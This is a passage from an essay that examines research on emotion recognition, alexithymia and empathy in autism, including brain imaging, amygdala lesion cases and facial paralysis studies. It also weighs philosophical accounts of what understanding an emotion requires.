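
In *Brain activity during facial processing in autism spectrum disorder*, Costa, Cristea and colleagues (2021) pooled 35 studies of 655 autistic and 668 non-autistic people. Non-autistic people had a stronger response in one cluster, mostly in the left amygdala. The difference appeared in studies of adults but not of children and adolescents. When they instead mapped each group's activity separately and compared the maps, they found no significant difference, although fewer studies had the data for this comparison.

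The cluster is also limited as evidence because Costa and colleagues left out studies that had reported no significant difference between the groups. It can therefore indicate where differences tend to occur when researchers find any, but not how often researchers find differences or how large those differences are.

Other pooled analyses have produced conflicting results. Boisvert, Pilon and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct neural alterations in schizophrenia and autism*, included only adults between 18 and 40 and found less activity in the left amygdala during emotional tasks. This result varied little between studies and showed no sign of publication bias. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of functional magnetic resonance imaging studies in autism spectrum disorders* (2023) also singles out the left amygdala. Ammons and colleagues, however, found no significant group differences anywhere.

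The newest analysis, *Neuroimaging Evidence of Facial Emotion Processing in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Chen et al., 2025), pooled 25 studies of 632 autistic and 568 non-autistic people and found no significant difference in the amygdala, even at a lenient threshold. The only difference that survived correction for the many brain locations tested was a weaker response in the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the front of the brain. The lenient threshold added the fusiform gyrus, the insula and a few other regions.

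Age may explain part of the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues included children and the clearest amygdala results come from adults. If the difference appears only in adulthood, it could result from many years of looking at faces differently, rather than being the early cause that the amygdala theory proposed. The choice of comparison may also matter. Langenbach and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 13 studies in which the amygdala difference appeared when experimenters compared emotional faces with things that were not faces, but not when they compared emotional faces with neutral ones.

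On balance, autistic adults may have a somewhat weaker response in the left amygdala when they look at faces in some experiments. This is far from showing that they process emotions through words without involving the amygdala. The pooled studies also mix tasks that require labels with tasks that do not, so their averages cannot show whether using words explains the weaker response.

### From brain activity to feeling

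Even if later studies established a weaker amygdala response in autistic people, concluding that they feel less would require inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. Scanning experiments ordinarily start with the mental state. Experimenters frighten people and observe that the amygdala responds. This doesn't show that a person is afraid whenever the amygdala responds, or feels nothing when it doesn't.

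A brain region that responds to many things is a poor guide to any one of them, because a scan will often show it responding when the mental state in question is absent. In an invented example, the amygdala responds noticeably in 80% of cases in which someone shares another person's feeling and in 50% of cases in which they do not. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, an active amygdala raises the probability that the person shares the feeling from 50% to about 62%, and an inactive one lowers it to about 29%.

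The amygdala responds to many things. The review of facial recognition in autism reports that amygdala neurons can respond to touch, sight and signals from the internal organs. In the habituation experiment, the amygdala responded to neutral faces, and in Langenbach's experiment it responded to faces that people only had to match with an identical photograph. The same caution applies to results that seem to favour autistic people, so the stronger response that Lassalle and colleagues found does not show that their participants felt more fear than anyone else.

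The finding by Chen and colleagues can be interpreted in different ways, and the scan alone cannot show which is right. The weaker response was clearest in a part of the left inferior frontal gyrus that belongs to Broca's area, which neuroscientists have long associated with speech. This could mean that autistic people use words less than others when they look at emotional faces, which would contradict premise 2. But Sato and colleagues associate the same gyrus with motor resonance, in which seeing a movement activates some of the brain regions used to make it. The weaker response might therefore mean that autistic people mirror expressions less.

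Chen and colleagues also found signs of extra activity in visual regions when autistic people explicitly judged emotions, which they suggest might be compensation. The result is exploratory and was not significant after statistical correction. If it holds up, some autistic people may be compensating through extra visual processing rather than by reasoning about the face in words.

### People with a damaged amygdala

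Scans show which regions are active during a task, but not whether people need those regions to do it. Researchers can test this for the amygdala by studying people whose amygdala no longer works.

*Case of Asperger's Syndrome and Lesion of the Right Amygdala* (Koelkebeck, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) reviews several patients with amygdala damage. Of two people with damage on both sides, one correctly named two of ten frightened faces and the other named five, while healthy young adults average about eight. Both named seven of ten angry faces and all ten happy ones. A group of nine people with damage on both sides also had substantial difficulty recognizing fear, but none had trouble with happiness.

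People can label at least some expressions accurately without a working amygdala. Happy faces may be easy because a smile is so distinctive. But amygdala damage considerably impairs the recognition of fear, which counts against the idea that words can easily replace the amygdala. If a rule such as "wide eyes and open mouth mean fear" were enough, adults who can speak and reason should be able to use it, and these patients mostly did not.

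The case of the best-known patient, known as S.M., suggests why. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala on both sides, and she is very poor at recognising fear in faces. In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues found that she hardly looked at the eyes. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear about as well as other people, but the improvement lasted only while they kept reminding her. Her amygdala had apparently helped direct her attention to the useful part of the face, and an explicit instruction could temporarily do the same. This is close to what Livingston and Happé call shallow compensation. It also fits the gaze experiments in autism, where the amygdala's response depends on where people look.

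Koelkebeck and colleagues describe a 34-year-old autistic man with a lesion that included his right amygdala. He named 30 of 50 expressions correctly. He recognised every sad face and seven of eight happy ones, but only two of eight angry faces and two of four frightened ones, and he called half of the neutral faces sad. In the scanner, his left amygdala responded to angry faces, although he usually misnamed them. Neither amygdala responded detectably to frightened faces, although he named two of them correctly. The numbers are very small, and his autism, his lesion or his medication could each have affected them, but in his case an amygdala response did not reliably predict whether he would name an expression correctly.

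S.M. is also the most informative case on how amygdala damage affects feeling. In a 2011 study, Feinstein and colleagues took her to a shop that sold snakes and spiders and to a haunted house, and showed her frightening films. She did not report or show fear. She was curious about the snakes and wanted to touch them. Other kinds of film still aroused other emotions in her, so losing the amygdala had not left her without feelings.

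S.M.'s amygdala damage had not entirely removed her fear either. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues asked her and two other people with the same kind of damage to breathe air containing a high concentration of carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocating. All three panicked. The amygdala seems to matter for fear of things a person sees or hears, but people can feel terror without it when the threat comes from inside the body. A person with no working amygdala can therefore name the fear in a face, if she looks at its eyes, and can be frightened herself. If an autistic person also names that fear correctly and her amygdala responds a little less than average, the weaker response is not a good reason to conclude that she feels nothing.

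## Whether autistic people name feelings without sharing them

Brain scans are a poor guide to what someone feels, so testing premise 3 takes other evidence, such as people's own reports and how their faces and bodies respond to someone in distress. A few clear cases would be enough, but each would have to be a person who names emotions accurately and doesn't respond to them. Researchers have rarely measured both naming and response in the same people.

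Studies of empathy in autism have long had conflicting results. Bird and Cook (2013), in *Mixed emotions*, describe autistic groups that scored lower than others on empathy questionnaires, and autistic children who said they shared less of what story characters felt. They also describe studies in which autistic people reported as much empathy as anyone else, or more, and in which autistic children reacted to other people's emotions in an entirely typical way.

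### The alexithymia hypothesis

Bird and Cook think alexithymia explains much of the disagreement. Someone with alexithymia may know that she is feeling something without knowing whether it is sadness, anger or fear. *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, a 2019 meta-analysis, puts the rate of high alexithymia at about 50% among autistic people and 5% in the general population. According to the alexithymia hypothesis, when autistic people have trouble recognising emotions or respond less to them, the cause is alexithymia and not autism itself. A study would then find a deficit only if it happened to recruit many autistic people with alexithymia.

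Trouble with one's own feelings can affect how well one reads other people's. Bird and Cook point to growing agreement among researchers that people use some of the same mental processes to feel an emotion and to recognise it in someone else.

An ordinary comparison of autistic and non-autistic people cannot test the hypothesis, because the groups differ in alexithymia as well as autism. Researchers therefore choose groups with a similar mix of high and low alexithymia. The groups should still differ if autism itself matters, whereas results should vary with alexithymia within each group if alexithymia is responsible. Researchers usually measure alexithymia with a questionnaire, the Toronto Alexithymia Scale. Its weakness is that people with little insight into their feelings must report how much insight they have.

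An autistic person who responds weakly because of alexithymia still responds weakly, so the hypothesis does not directly refute premise 3. But it implies that the people who respond least to others' emotions should also be worse at naming them, which fits poorly with the argument from compensation.

### Alexithymia and naming expressions

Cook, Brewer and colleagues (2013), in *Alexithymia, not autism, predicts poor recognition of emotional facial expressions*, tested this with 16 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults. Five people in each group had high alexithymia. The experimenters blended photographs to make faces between anger and disgust, or between surprise and fear. Participants saw each face for 0.8 seconds and then chose one of the two words. The more precisely someone labels the faces, the narrower the range of blends over which their answers shift from one word to the other.

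The autistic and non-autistic groups seemed equally precise, though an experiment this small could have missed a difference. People with more alexithymia were less precise, with correlations of 0.52 for anger and disgust and 0.39 for surprise and fear. After allowing for age, sex and IQ, alexithymia explained a further 27% of the variation in precision in the first task and 12% in the second. Autistic traits then explained another 0.8% and 5.1%, neither statistically significant. Alexithymia and autistic traits were themselves strongly correlated (0.64), which makes their effects hard to separate in a sample of 32 people.

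The same volunteers also saw pairs of faces and judged whether the two were identical. Alexithymia made no detectable difference to these judgments. People with alexithymia seem to see that two expressions differ but have trouble saying what the difference means. This could explain why some autistic people in earlier studies matched expressions or postures well but named them badly. The evidence is better for anger and disgust than for surprise and fear, because the volunteers could barely tell the surprised and frightened faces apart.

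*Recognition of facial expressions in autism* (Gehdu, Tsantani and colleagues, 2023) compared a larger sample of 66 autistic adults with 66 non-autistic adults from the general population, without matching the groups for alexithymia. Participants saw each face for half a second, sometimes with a surgical mask over the nose and mouth, and chose from seven labels. The 46 autistic people with high alexithymia named fewer expressions correctly than the comparison group. The 20 with low alexithymia did about as well as the comparison group, with or without masks on the faces. With only 20 people in that group, though, the experiment would miss a gap of half a standard deviation about half the time. *Facial emotion recognition in autistic adult females correlates with alexithymia, not autism* (Ola and Gullon-Scott, 2020) found the same pattern among 83 autistic women, who watched more realistic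 displays of complex emotions.

Some results do not fit the alexithymia explanation. *Differences Between Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults in the Recognition of Anger* (Keating, Fraser and colleagues, 2021) found that autistic adults had more difficulty recognising anger from facial movement, even after controlling for alexithymia. *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* reports that adolescents with more autistic traits were worse at recognising emotions, and that alexithymia did not account for the link. Parents supplied the ratings in that study, however, and they may not know how well a teenager can identify their own feelings. Alexithymia probably explains much of the difficulty among adults, but not all of it.

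This makes premises 1 and 3 hard to combine. The autistic people who label emotions as accurately as non-autistic people, as premise 1 requires, disproportionately have low alexithymia. If alexithymia also weakens people's response to others, they are less likely to have the weakened response that premise 3 requires.

### Responding to another person's pain

Silani and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to judge their own feelings while looking at pictures, some of which showed illness, injury or death. People with more alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own feelings, had less activity in the anterior insula, a region of cortex that helps to represent the state of the body. They also reported less empathy on a questionnaire. Autistic people without alexithymia had typical activity. But a person with alexithymia might share someone's distress and not be able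 to report it.

In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia* (2010), Bird, Silani and colleagues tried to measure the response without using such reports. They tested 18 autistic men, 15 of them diagnosed with Asperger syndrome, and 18 non-autistic men with similar levels of alexithymia. Most brought a romantic partner, relative or friend, who sat next to the scanner. Each pair had electrodes on their hands, and a mirror let the man in the scanner see both hands. A coloured arrow showed who was about to get an electric shock and whether it would hurt. The men did not need to read faces, so difficulty doing so could not affect the result.

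The more alexithymia a man had, the less his left anterior insula responded when the other person was in pain. The correlation was about −0.5 in both groups. After controlling for alexithymia, Bird and colleagues found no difference between autistic and non-autistic men. However, an experiment with 18 people in each group would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations about a third of the time. Insula activity, like amygdala activity, is also only indirect evidence of feeling. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* (Raman, Ringold and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar, later result from Lassalle and colleagues. In that experiment the autistic group did have weaker activity in several regions while viewing others' pain, but the difference disappeared after controlling for alexithymia.

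The average autistic person may still respond less strongly than the average non-autistic person. Bird and colleagues deliberately recruited groups with similar levels of alexithymia, and they expect that a representative autistic group would have a weaker insula response because alexithymia is more common among autistic people.

The men also rated how pleasant or unpleasant each shock was, from −10 to +10. The other person's painful shocks averaged −4.6 in the autistic group and −5.5 in the comparison group, which is not a significant difference. The groups differed more on the other person's harmless shocks, which the non-autistic men rated as slightly pleasant (2.1) and the autistic men as slightly unpleasant (−1.2). They differed in the same way on harmless shocks to themselves, so this probably reflects how they used the scale rather than how much they cared about the other person.

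Alexithymia predicted insula activity but not these ratings. Bird and colleagues speculate that the men with alexithymia were following a rule, perhaps about what a person is supposed to say when someone close to him is hurt. If so, these men come closer to premise 3 than anyone else in these experiments, because they gave the expected answer despite a weaker insula response. But half of them were not autistic, and they were rating their own reaction rather than naming someone else's emotion.

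The results of questionnaire studies are less consistent. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Mul and colleagues in which alexithymia accounted for the difference between autistic and non-autistic people in affective empathy but not in cognitive empathy. In another study, by Shah and colleagues, an autism diagnosis predicted both kinds of empathy better than alexithymia did.

People with alexithymia may also differ in how much they feel. *The Impact of a Novel Mimicry Task for Increasing Emotion Recognition* distinguishes two types. People with type 1 have weaker emotional reactions, or suppress them severely. People with type 2 react as strongly as anyone else but have trouble interpreting and describing their reactions. Only type 1 could support premise 3, and a high total score on an alexithymia questionnaire does not show which type a person has.

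### How autistic adults experience their own emotions

An autistic person might rely on words to read other people because her own feelings are too muddled to guide her. Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook (2026), in *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*, tested this idea with 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and non-verbal reasoning ability.

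Participants first saw pairs of pictures that reliably make people angry, happy or sad, and rated how similar the two feelings were, without having to name them. Someone who rates the feelings from an anger-inducing picture and a saddening one as very different distinguishes clearly between anger and sadness. Participants then repeatedly chose which picture made them feel angrier, happier or sadder. A person who says picture A makes them angrier than B, and B angrier than C, but then picks C over A, has responded inconsistently. Participants also wrote definitions of 20 emotion words, which an experimenter scored for accuracy. Software compared the meanings of the definitions to show how clearly each person distinguished one emotion from another. Finally, participants rated the emotions in moving-dot faces, as in the 2023 experiment.

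After controlling for alexithymia, Keating and colleagues found no significant difference between autistic and non-autistic people on any measure of feeling or concepts. The strength of the evidence that the groups are alike varies by measure. The Bayes factor in favour of no difference was about 5 for consistency, which is moderate evidence, and 2.5 for the accuracy of definitions. It was only 1.2 for how well people kept anger, happiness and sadness apart, which is close to no evidence either way.

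The groups did differ in what predicted their skill at reading faces. Non-autistic adults who distinguished their own feelings more finely were better at recognising other people's emotions. Among autistic adults, the only significant predictor was how well they defined emotion words. This is some of the best support so far for premise 2, and it fits the earlier hint that vocabulary may matter more than non-verbal reasoning for autistic people.

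The contrast between the groups is not clean, however. Keating and colleagues also used machine learning to rank 19 possible predictors of emotion recognition by how much each contributed. In the autistic group, the top predictor was how well people kept their own anger, happiness and sadness apart. Definitions came second in both groups. Both groups may therefore draw on feelings and words, perhaps in different proportions. Good definitions also predicted accuracy in autistic adults whose own emotions seemed about as consistent and distinct as other people's. The experiment did not measure whether they felt anything for the people whose faces they saw, but it gives no reason to think that people who use words to recognise emotions have little feeling to draw on.

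### Strong responses

Some autistic people seem to respond to others' emotions more strongly than non-autistic people do. Raman and colleagues gave questionnaires to autistic and non-autistic people aged 8 to 17. The autistic group scored lower on taking another person's perspective but higher on personal distress, which means becoming upset oneself when someone else is in trouble. Alexithymia accounted for most of both differences, so in this study it was apparently associated with more distress. Personal distress differs from concern, since an upset person may want to leave the room instead of helping. But it is still an emotional response to another's emotion, which premise 3 rules out.

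Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production*, used a webcam to film 27 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults as they looked at 32 photographs of people in pleasant or unpleasant situations and said how closely their feelings matched those of the person shown. Software tracked their facial movements. When the experimenters sorted the autistic participants by expressiveness, 8 of the 27 formed a group whose faces moved much more than the others', for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Averaging everyone together could hide a group like this if other autistic people show very little expression.

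The group is small and not sharply defined, and people can make strong facial expressions without feeling much. The expressions in this group also matched the mood of the picture less often. Still, the more expressive autistic participants tended to be worse at recognising the emotions in the photographs. If that trend is real and the expressions reflect feeling, these people responded strongly but labelled emotions less accurately, which is the reverse of what premise 3 describes.

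In a survey that Kimber, Verrier and Connolly published in 2023, autistic adults also described sharing other people's feelings so intensely that it was distressing. People who volunteer for a survey about empathy may have stronger views about it than most, and the survey cannot show how common the experience is. But people who feel this way may turn away or go quiet, and an observer could easily mistake that for indifference.

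### The double empathy problem

Observers might make that mistake often. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people each have trouble understanding how the other experiences the world, yet psychologists usually attribute the failure to the autistic person alone. He called this the "double empathy problem".

There is good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Sheppard and colleagues filmed people reacting to small events, such as hearing a joke or having to wait, and asked non-autistic viewers to work out what had happened. The viewers were generally less accurate when the person on film was autistic. This fits Keating and colleagues' finding that autistic and non-autistic adults moved their faces differently when posing the same emotions.

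It is less clear that autistic people read one another better. *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production* describes an experiment by Brewer and colleagues in which autistic and non-autistic viewers both found expressions posed by autistic people harder to recognise than those posed by non-autistic people. Autistic people may therefore show emotion in individual ways rather than in a common style that other autistic people can read.

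Experiments on communication have also produced mixed results. In 2020 Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass a story along chains of eight people. Chains of only autistic people kept as many details as chains of only non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. The researchers repeated the experiment with 311 people and reported in 2025 that mixed chains did about as well as the others. Critics including Lucy Livingston, who led the survey of compensation strategies, have argued that researchers use the term "double empathy" too loosely and that many of the tests measure something other than empathy. For example, passing on a story accurately does not require sharing anyone's feelings.

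Even if Milton's broader theory is wrong, the viewers' mistakes matter for premise 3. Autistic people's reputation for lacking empathy comes partly from how they appear to others, and non-autistic observers are not very good at judging what they feel.

### The contrast with psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. It matters here because the brother in the college-fund story might know how the man would feel and not care.

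The psychologist James Blair studied psychopathy and autism by measuring skin conductance, which rises when an emotional response makes a person sweat slightly. In the late 1990s, he and his colleagues found that men with psychopathy responded less than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress. In a separate experiment, autistic children, like other children, responded more to such pictures than to neutral ones. Jones and colleagues later compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies said they cared less about other people's feelings but could work out what others were thinking, while the autistic boys had more difficulty working out thoughts but reported caring about as much as other boys.

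Psychopathy is therefore a closer example of naming feelings accurately without sharing them, though not a perfect one. Several studies have found that people with psychopathic traits are worse than others at recognising some expressions, particularly fear. Their lack of emotional response may also depend on what they are trying to do. In 2013 Meffert and colleagues reported that offenders with psychopathy had weaker brain responses than other men while simply watching films of one hand caressing or hurting another, but the difference shrank considerably when the experimenters asked them to empathise.

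### Who might fit premise 3

An autistic person who names feelings without sharing them would most likely have type 1 alexithymia and good verbal skills, and would have learned to name emotions accurately anyway. Such people may well exist. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, alexithymia left most of the variation in precision unexplained, so some people with high alexithymia could label expressions well. But none of these studies found anyone who named others' emotions accurately and had no emotional response to them. The strongest results show a weaker response in one brain region.

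A person who labels emotions correctly but feels little would also usually not be autistic. If about 1 in 127 people is autistic and half of them have high alexithymia, compared with 5% of everyone else, then more than nine in ten people with high alexithymia are not autistic.

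## What it takes to understand an emotion

According to premise 4, someone who labels an emotion without affective engagement does not understand how the other person feels. But "understand" can mean at least five things here, and the premise is true for only some of them.

### Five senses of understanding

The least demanding sense of understanding is sorting, which means matching cases to the right emotion word. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) describes programs that do little more than this. Such a program analyses a video of someone's face, picks an emotion and gives the response it has learned is most appropriate. It cannot represent the thoughts that caused the emotion. Given a video of the man with the bank statements, it might output "anger" without any information about his brother or the money.

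Causal knowledge is knowing what causes an emotion and what it leads to, well enough to predict and explain it. A small child may know that her father slams doors after her uncle phones, that this is a bad time to ask him for anything, and that he will be sorry in an hour. She knows a lot about his anger even if she hasn't learned the word "anger".

Simulation means producing in oneself a state like the other person's. It can happen with very little knowledge. Schaich Borg and Read mention rats that freeze when another rat freezes, perhaps only because they do not distinguish the other animal's state from their own. Such a rat may not know what frightened the first one.

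Understanding an emotion can also mean knowing what it is like, usually from having felt it. A woman with type 2 alexithymia, who feels strongly but struggles to interpret her feelings, may know what it is like to be furious and still hesitate over the word for it.

Finally, concern means responding fittingly to someone's emotion, by being moved by it and wanting to help. Suppose a woman thinks her quiet neighbour is grieving and brings him soup, when he is only tired. She shows concern even though she has misread him, and Schaich Borg and Read note that many accounts would still count this as empathy. The brother in the college-fund story may have had accuracy without concern. He may even have known what it is like to be cheated, but he took the money anyway.

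Many definitions of empathy combine several of these. Schaich Borg and Read quote one by the philosopher Joel Smith, who holds that a person empathises only if she is aware that someone has a feeling, is aware of what that feeling is like, and on this basis is aware of how the other person feels. A labelling test measures roughly the first part. Smith and a psychologist who uses such a test could disagree about whether someone understands anger even if they agree about everything that person can do.

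### Theory and simulation

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people work out what others feel, and premise 4 looks much more plausible on one than on the other.

On the theory-based account, people have general knowledge of how minds work, much as they know how objects fall, and they apply it to particular cases. Saxe and Houlihan (2018) defend a version of this account in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*. They argue that an isolated facial expression is an ambiguous and noisy guide to emotion, and that observers identify a specific emotion by inferring how the person appraises an event in light of her goals, beliefs, moral values and costs. The man in the story wanted his daughter to go to college, believed he could trust his brother, and presumably thinks brothers should not steal. If any of these were different, his likely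 emotion would be different too.

A Bayesian model can also reason backwards, from an emotion to the beliefs behind it. An observer can reason in either direction without feeling anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance that the man already knew about the withdrawals, and that he had an 80% chance of looking calm on opening the statements if he knew and a 5% chance if he did not. The probability that he knew and looked calm is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that he did not know and looked calm is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If he looks calm, the probability that he knew is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

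The rival account is simulation, the idea that people can use their own minds as working models of other minds. An engineer who wants to know how air will flow over a wing can calculate it or test a small wing in a wind tunnel. Similarly, a reader can imagine that her own brother has emptied her child's account, notice what she starts to feel, and attribute that feeling to the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* dates the modern form of this account to two 1986 articles, by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, and finds forerunners in David Hume's and Adam Smith's writing on sympathy.

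In 2005 Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada used simulation to explain how people recognise emotions in faces. Their main evidence was that people who had trouble producing fear, disgust or anger also had trouble recognising that same emotion in a face. This makes sense if recognising disgust involves becoming slightly disgusted. If people recognised it from general knowledge, it would be unclear why someone who had stopped feeling disgust would also forget what a disgusted face looks like.

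Goldman and Sripada considered four ways an observer might use her own emotional responses to recognize an emotion in someone's face. She might try out an emotion, let it begin to produce an expression, and check whether that expression matches the face she sees. She might copy the face with her own muscles and identify the emotion from the resulting feeling. Her brain might represent the feedback from such a movement without her muscles moving. Or seeing the face might directly trigger the brain activity that accompanies the same emotion in her.

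The paired deficits are weaker evidence than they first appear, because damage to one thing can impair two abilities that depend on it. For example, S.M.'s trouble recognizing frightened faces seems to have come at least partly from not looking at the eyes, rather than from feeling no fear herself.

### Recognising expressions without making them

If people recognise expressions by copying them, preventing the copying should make recognition worse. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* (Prenger and MacDonald, 2018) reviews several experiments that found this effect. People who bit on a pen, which keeps the smiling muscles tense, were worse at recognising happiness. People who had received Botox, which stops muscles contracting, were worse at judging emotions from photographs of eyes than people who had received a cosmetic filler, which does not.

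These experiments suggest that a person's own face can influence how she reads other faces, but they do not show that she needs it to read them. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, compare this with speech. Watching a speaker's lips changes what people hear, but nobody concludes that hearing speech requires sight.

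People with Möbius syndrome provide a more direct test, because this rare condition paralyses most or all of the face from birth. Many of them also cannot move their eyes from side to side, and some have other vision problems, so a low score on a test of faces may have little to do with a lack of mimicry.

Bate, Cook and colleagues gave six people with Möbius sequence three tests of recognising expressions (*First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence*, 2013). Five scored unusually low on at least one test, but all five also had trouble recognising people or objects, or with basic vision. The sixth, a woman who could only pucker her mouth slightly, correctly named 51 of 60 expressions, close to her comparison group's average of 52, and 110 of 120 blended expressions, also about average.

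A supporter of simulation could reply that such tests are too easy because people have unlimited time to label fairly clear expressions. Vannuscorps and colleagues therefore gave 11 people with Möbius syndrome five harder tests and compared them with 25 highly educated young adults. In one test, each expression appeared for only 150 milliseconds. In others, participants had to name faint expressions, judge mental states from the eyes alone, or tell a genuine smile from a forced one.

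Two of the 11 passed all five tests. They also tended to make the same mistakes as the comparison group, so nothing suggested that they read faces in an unusual way. Both had severe paralysis, and when they tried to imitate the six basic expressions, viewers could not tell the expressions apart.

Two of the 11 participants passed all five tests, but the pass mark was strict. A participant failed a test by scoring more than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average, which about one typical person in five would do. If the five tests were unrelated, only about a third of typical people would pass them all. Among the nine who failed at least one test, those with poorer visual perception also tended to score lower on the first three tests. Two clear cases are enough to support Vannuscorps and colleagues' conclusion, which is only that people *can* recognise expressions efficiently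 without motor simulation.

### The reply from compensation

Goldman and Sripada had anticipated cases like these, suggesting that people who have lived with facial paralysis for a long time may recognise expressions normally through "a compensatory strategy". This is the idea behind premise 2, that equal scores can come from different processes. If they are right, we can learn little from people with Möbius syndrome about how everyone else recognises expressions.

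Vannuscorps and colleagues object that the reply protects the simulation theory from any evidence against it. The theory's defenders count poor recognition in people with paralysed faces as support, and they explain good recognition as compensation without saying what the compensatory strategy is or why other people would not develop it too. Similarly, anyone who claims that an autistic person's correct answers come from compensation needs some evidence that the person reached them by a different route.

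There is now a little evidence about how people with Möbius syndrome process facial expressions. Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2022), in *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of seven people with the condition and seven without it. Participants judged whether two faces shown one after the other were identical, then did the same with pictures blended from a horse and a cow. The groups were about equally accurate. In people without the condition, brain activity began to distinguish faces from animals within about 0.2 seconds, and the difference seemed to come partly from regions that plan movement. In people with the condition, the difference appeared later and seemed to involve the temporal lobe instead, which suggests a more purely visual route.

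With seven people in each group, an experiment could easily miss a difference in accuracy, and scalp recordings only imprecisely locate the source of brain activity. The task also only required people to notice whether a picture had changed, not to recognise an emotion.

The best evidence that movement matters comes from a larger experiment by Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026). *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition* tested 15 people with Möbius syndrome and 19 whose faces had become paralysed later in life. A physiotherapist who did not know their scores rated how much each person could still move their face. Neither group differed significantly from its comparison group in average accuracy. Within both groups, however, people who could move their faces more were better at recognising ambiguous expressions, with correlations of 0.64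 and 0.60. For clear expressions, the link was significant only in the Möbius group. Sessa and colleagues propose that people normally recognise clear expressions by sight and draw on their own facial movements when sight is not enough. They also think that moving one's face early in life helps one learn what clear expressions look like.

This is a sensible compromise, but one result is hard to reconcile with it. A statistical model predicted that a person with severe Möbius paralysis would recognise about 40% of the ambiguous expressions and a person with mild paralysis about 69%. In the same study, 117 adults without facial paralysis, recruited online, averaged 55%. If recognition depended mainly on facial movement, people with full movement should do best. The samples differ, and 15 people are too few for a precise prediction, but something else that varies with the severity of the paralysis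 may be involved. Sessa and colleagues checked several candidates, including visual perception, alexithymia and depression, and none explained the link between severity and recognition.

People can therefore recognise many expressions without copying them, although copying may help with difficult ones. This is only limited evidence against premise 4, because that premise is about affective engagement, not facial muscles. A person with Möbius syndrome may be deeply moved by a face she cannot imitate. Prenger and MacDonald describe a similar gap between feeling and facial expression in Parkinson's disease, which often stiffens the face. Patients watching funny videos showed much less amusement on their faces than other people did, but reported feeling about as much.

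*Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome* comes closer to measuring feeling itself. It compared 13 children with the syndrome and 16 without it as they watched changing facial expressions. Skin temperature and a heart measure linked to breathing both showed a weaker bodily response in the children with the syndrome, but they had only mild difficulty recognising the emotions. People can evidently still sort emotions when their bodily response is reduced, though none of these experiments included anyone who had no response at all.

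### Mary and the colour of bananas

A person could know everything about the causes and effects of an emotion without knowing what it is like to feel it. The best-known argument for this kind of gap is about colour. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see red. Jackson thought that if she left the room and saw a ripe tomato, she would learn what it is like to see red. He concluded that not all facts are physical.

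Many philosophers reject that conclusion, and Jackson himself later gave it up. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains new abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it on sight, but no new fact. Daniel Dennett denied that she would be surprised if she really knew everything. But most people on both sides accept that she gains something, which is enough to distinguish causal knowledge from knowing what an experience is like. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who saw no colours, came close to being a real Mary. He wrote that his theoretical knowledge could not help him understand "the true nature of colours".

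Research with blind people shows how much someone can know about colour without seeing it. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people to judge how similar various colours were from their names alone. The judgements of people blind from early in life formed roughly the same circle as those of sighted people, with orange between red and yellow. The blind participants must have learned these relations mostly from what others said.

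In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but made much the same inferences about why things have the colours they do. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations. In this experiment, blind adults had learned the explanations from conversation better than the labels, though one might expect people who learn about colour this way to pick up the labels first and the understanding later, if at all.

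This kind of knowledge is structural. It covers how things relate to one another and to their causes and effects, but not what they are like in themselves. John Locke wrote of a blind man who thought he had finally understood scarlet and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. The comparison made some sense, since both are bold and attract attention, but he still did not know what scarlet looks like.

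Structural knowledge probably covers more of an emotion than of a colour. We can easily imagine two people whose experiences of red and green are swapped, although both stop at red lights and call tomatoes red. Nobody could work out how red looks just from knowing which things are red. It is much harder to imagine a man who discovers the theft, tenses up, thinks that his brother has wronged him and wants to confront him, but experiences all this as what other people call joy. On the account that Bonard and Cortal describe, an emotion consists partly of an appraisal, a readiness to act and changes in the body, so someone who knows how these fit together in anger already knows a good part of what anger is.

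But structural knowledge may omit what matters most about an emotion to the person who has it. A scientist who had never felt anything bad could learn that people avoid grief, weep and sleep badly, and describe it as painful. She could predict their behaviour very well, but it is at least doubtful that she would know how bad grief is. Blind people are an imperfect model for her. They lack one sense but can compare colour with many other experiences, as Locke's man compared scarlet with a sound, while she would have no unpleasant feeling to start from.

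### The case that understanding requires feeling

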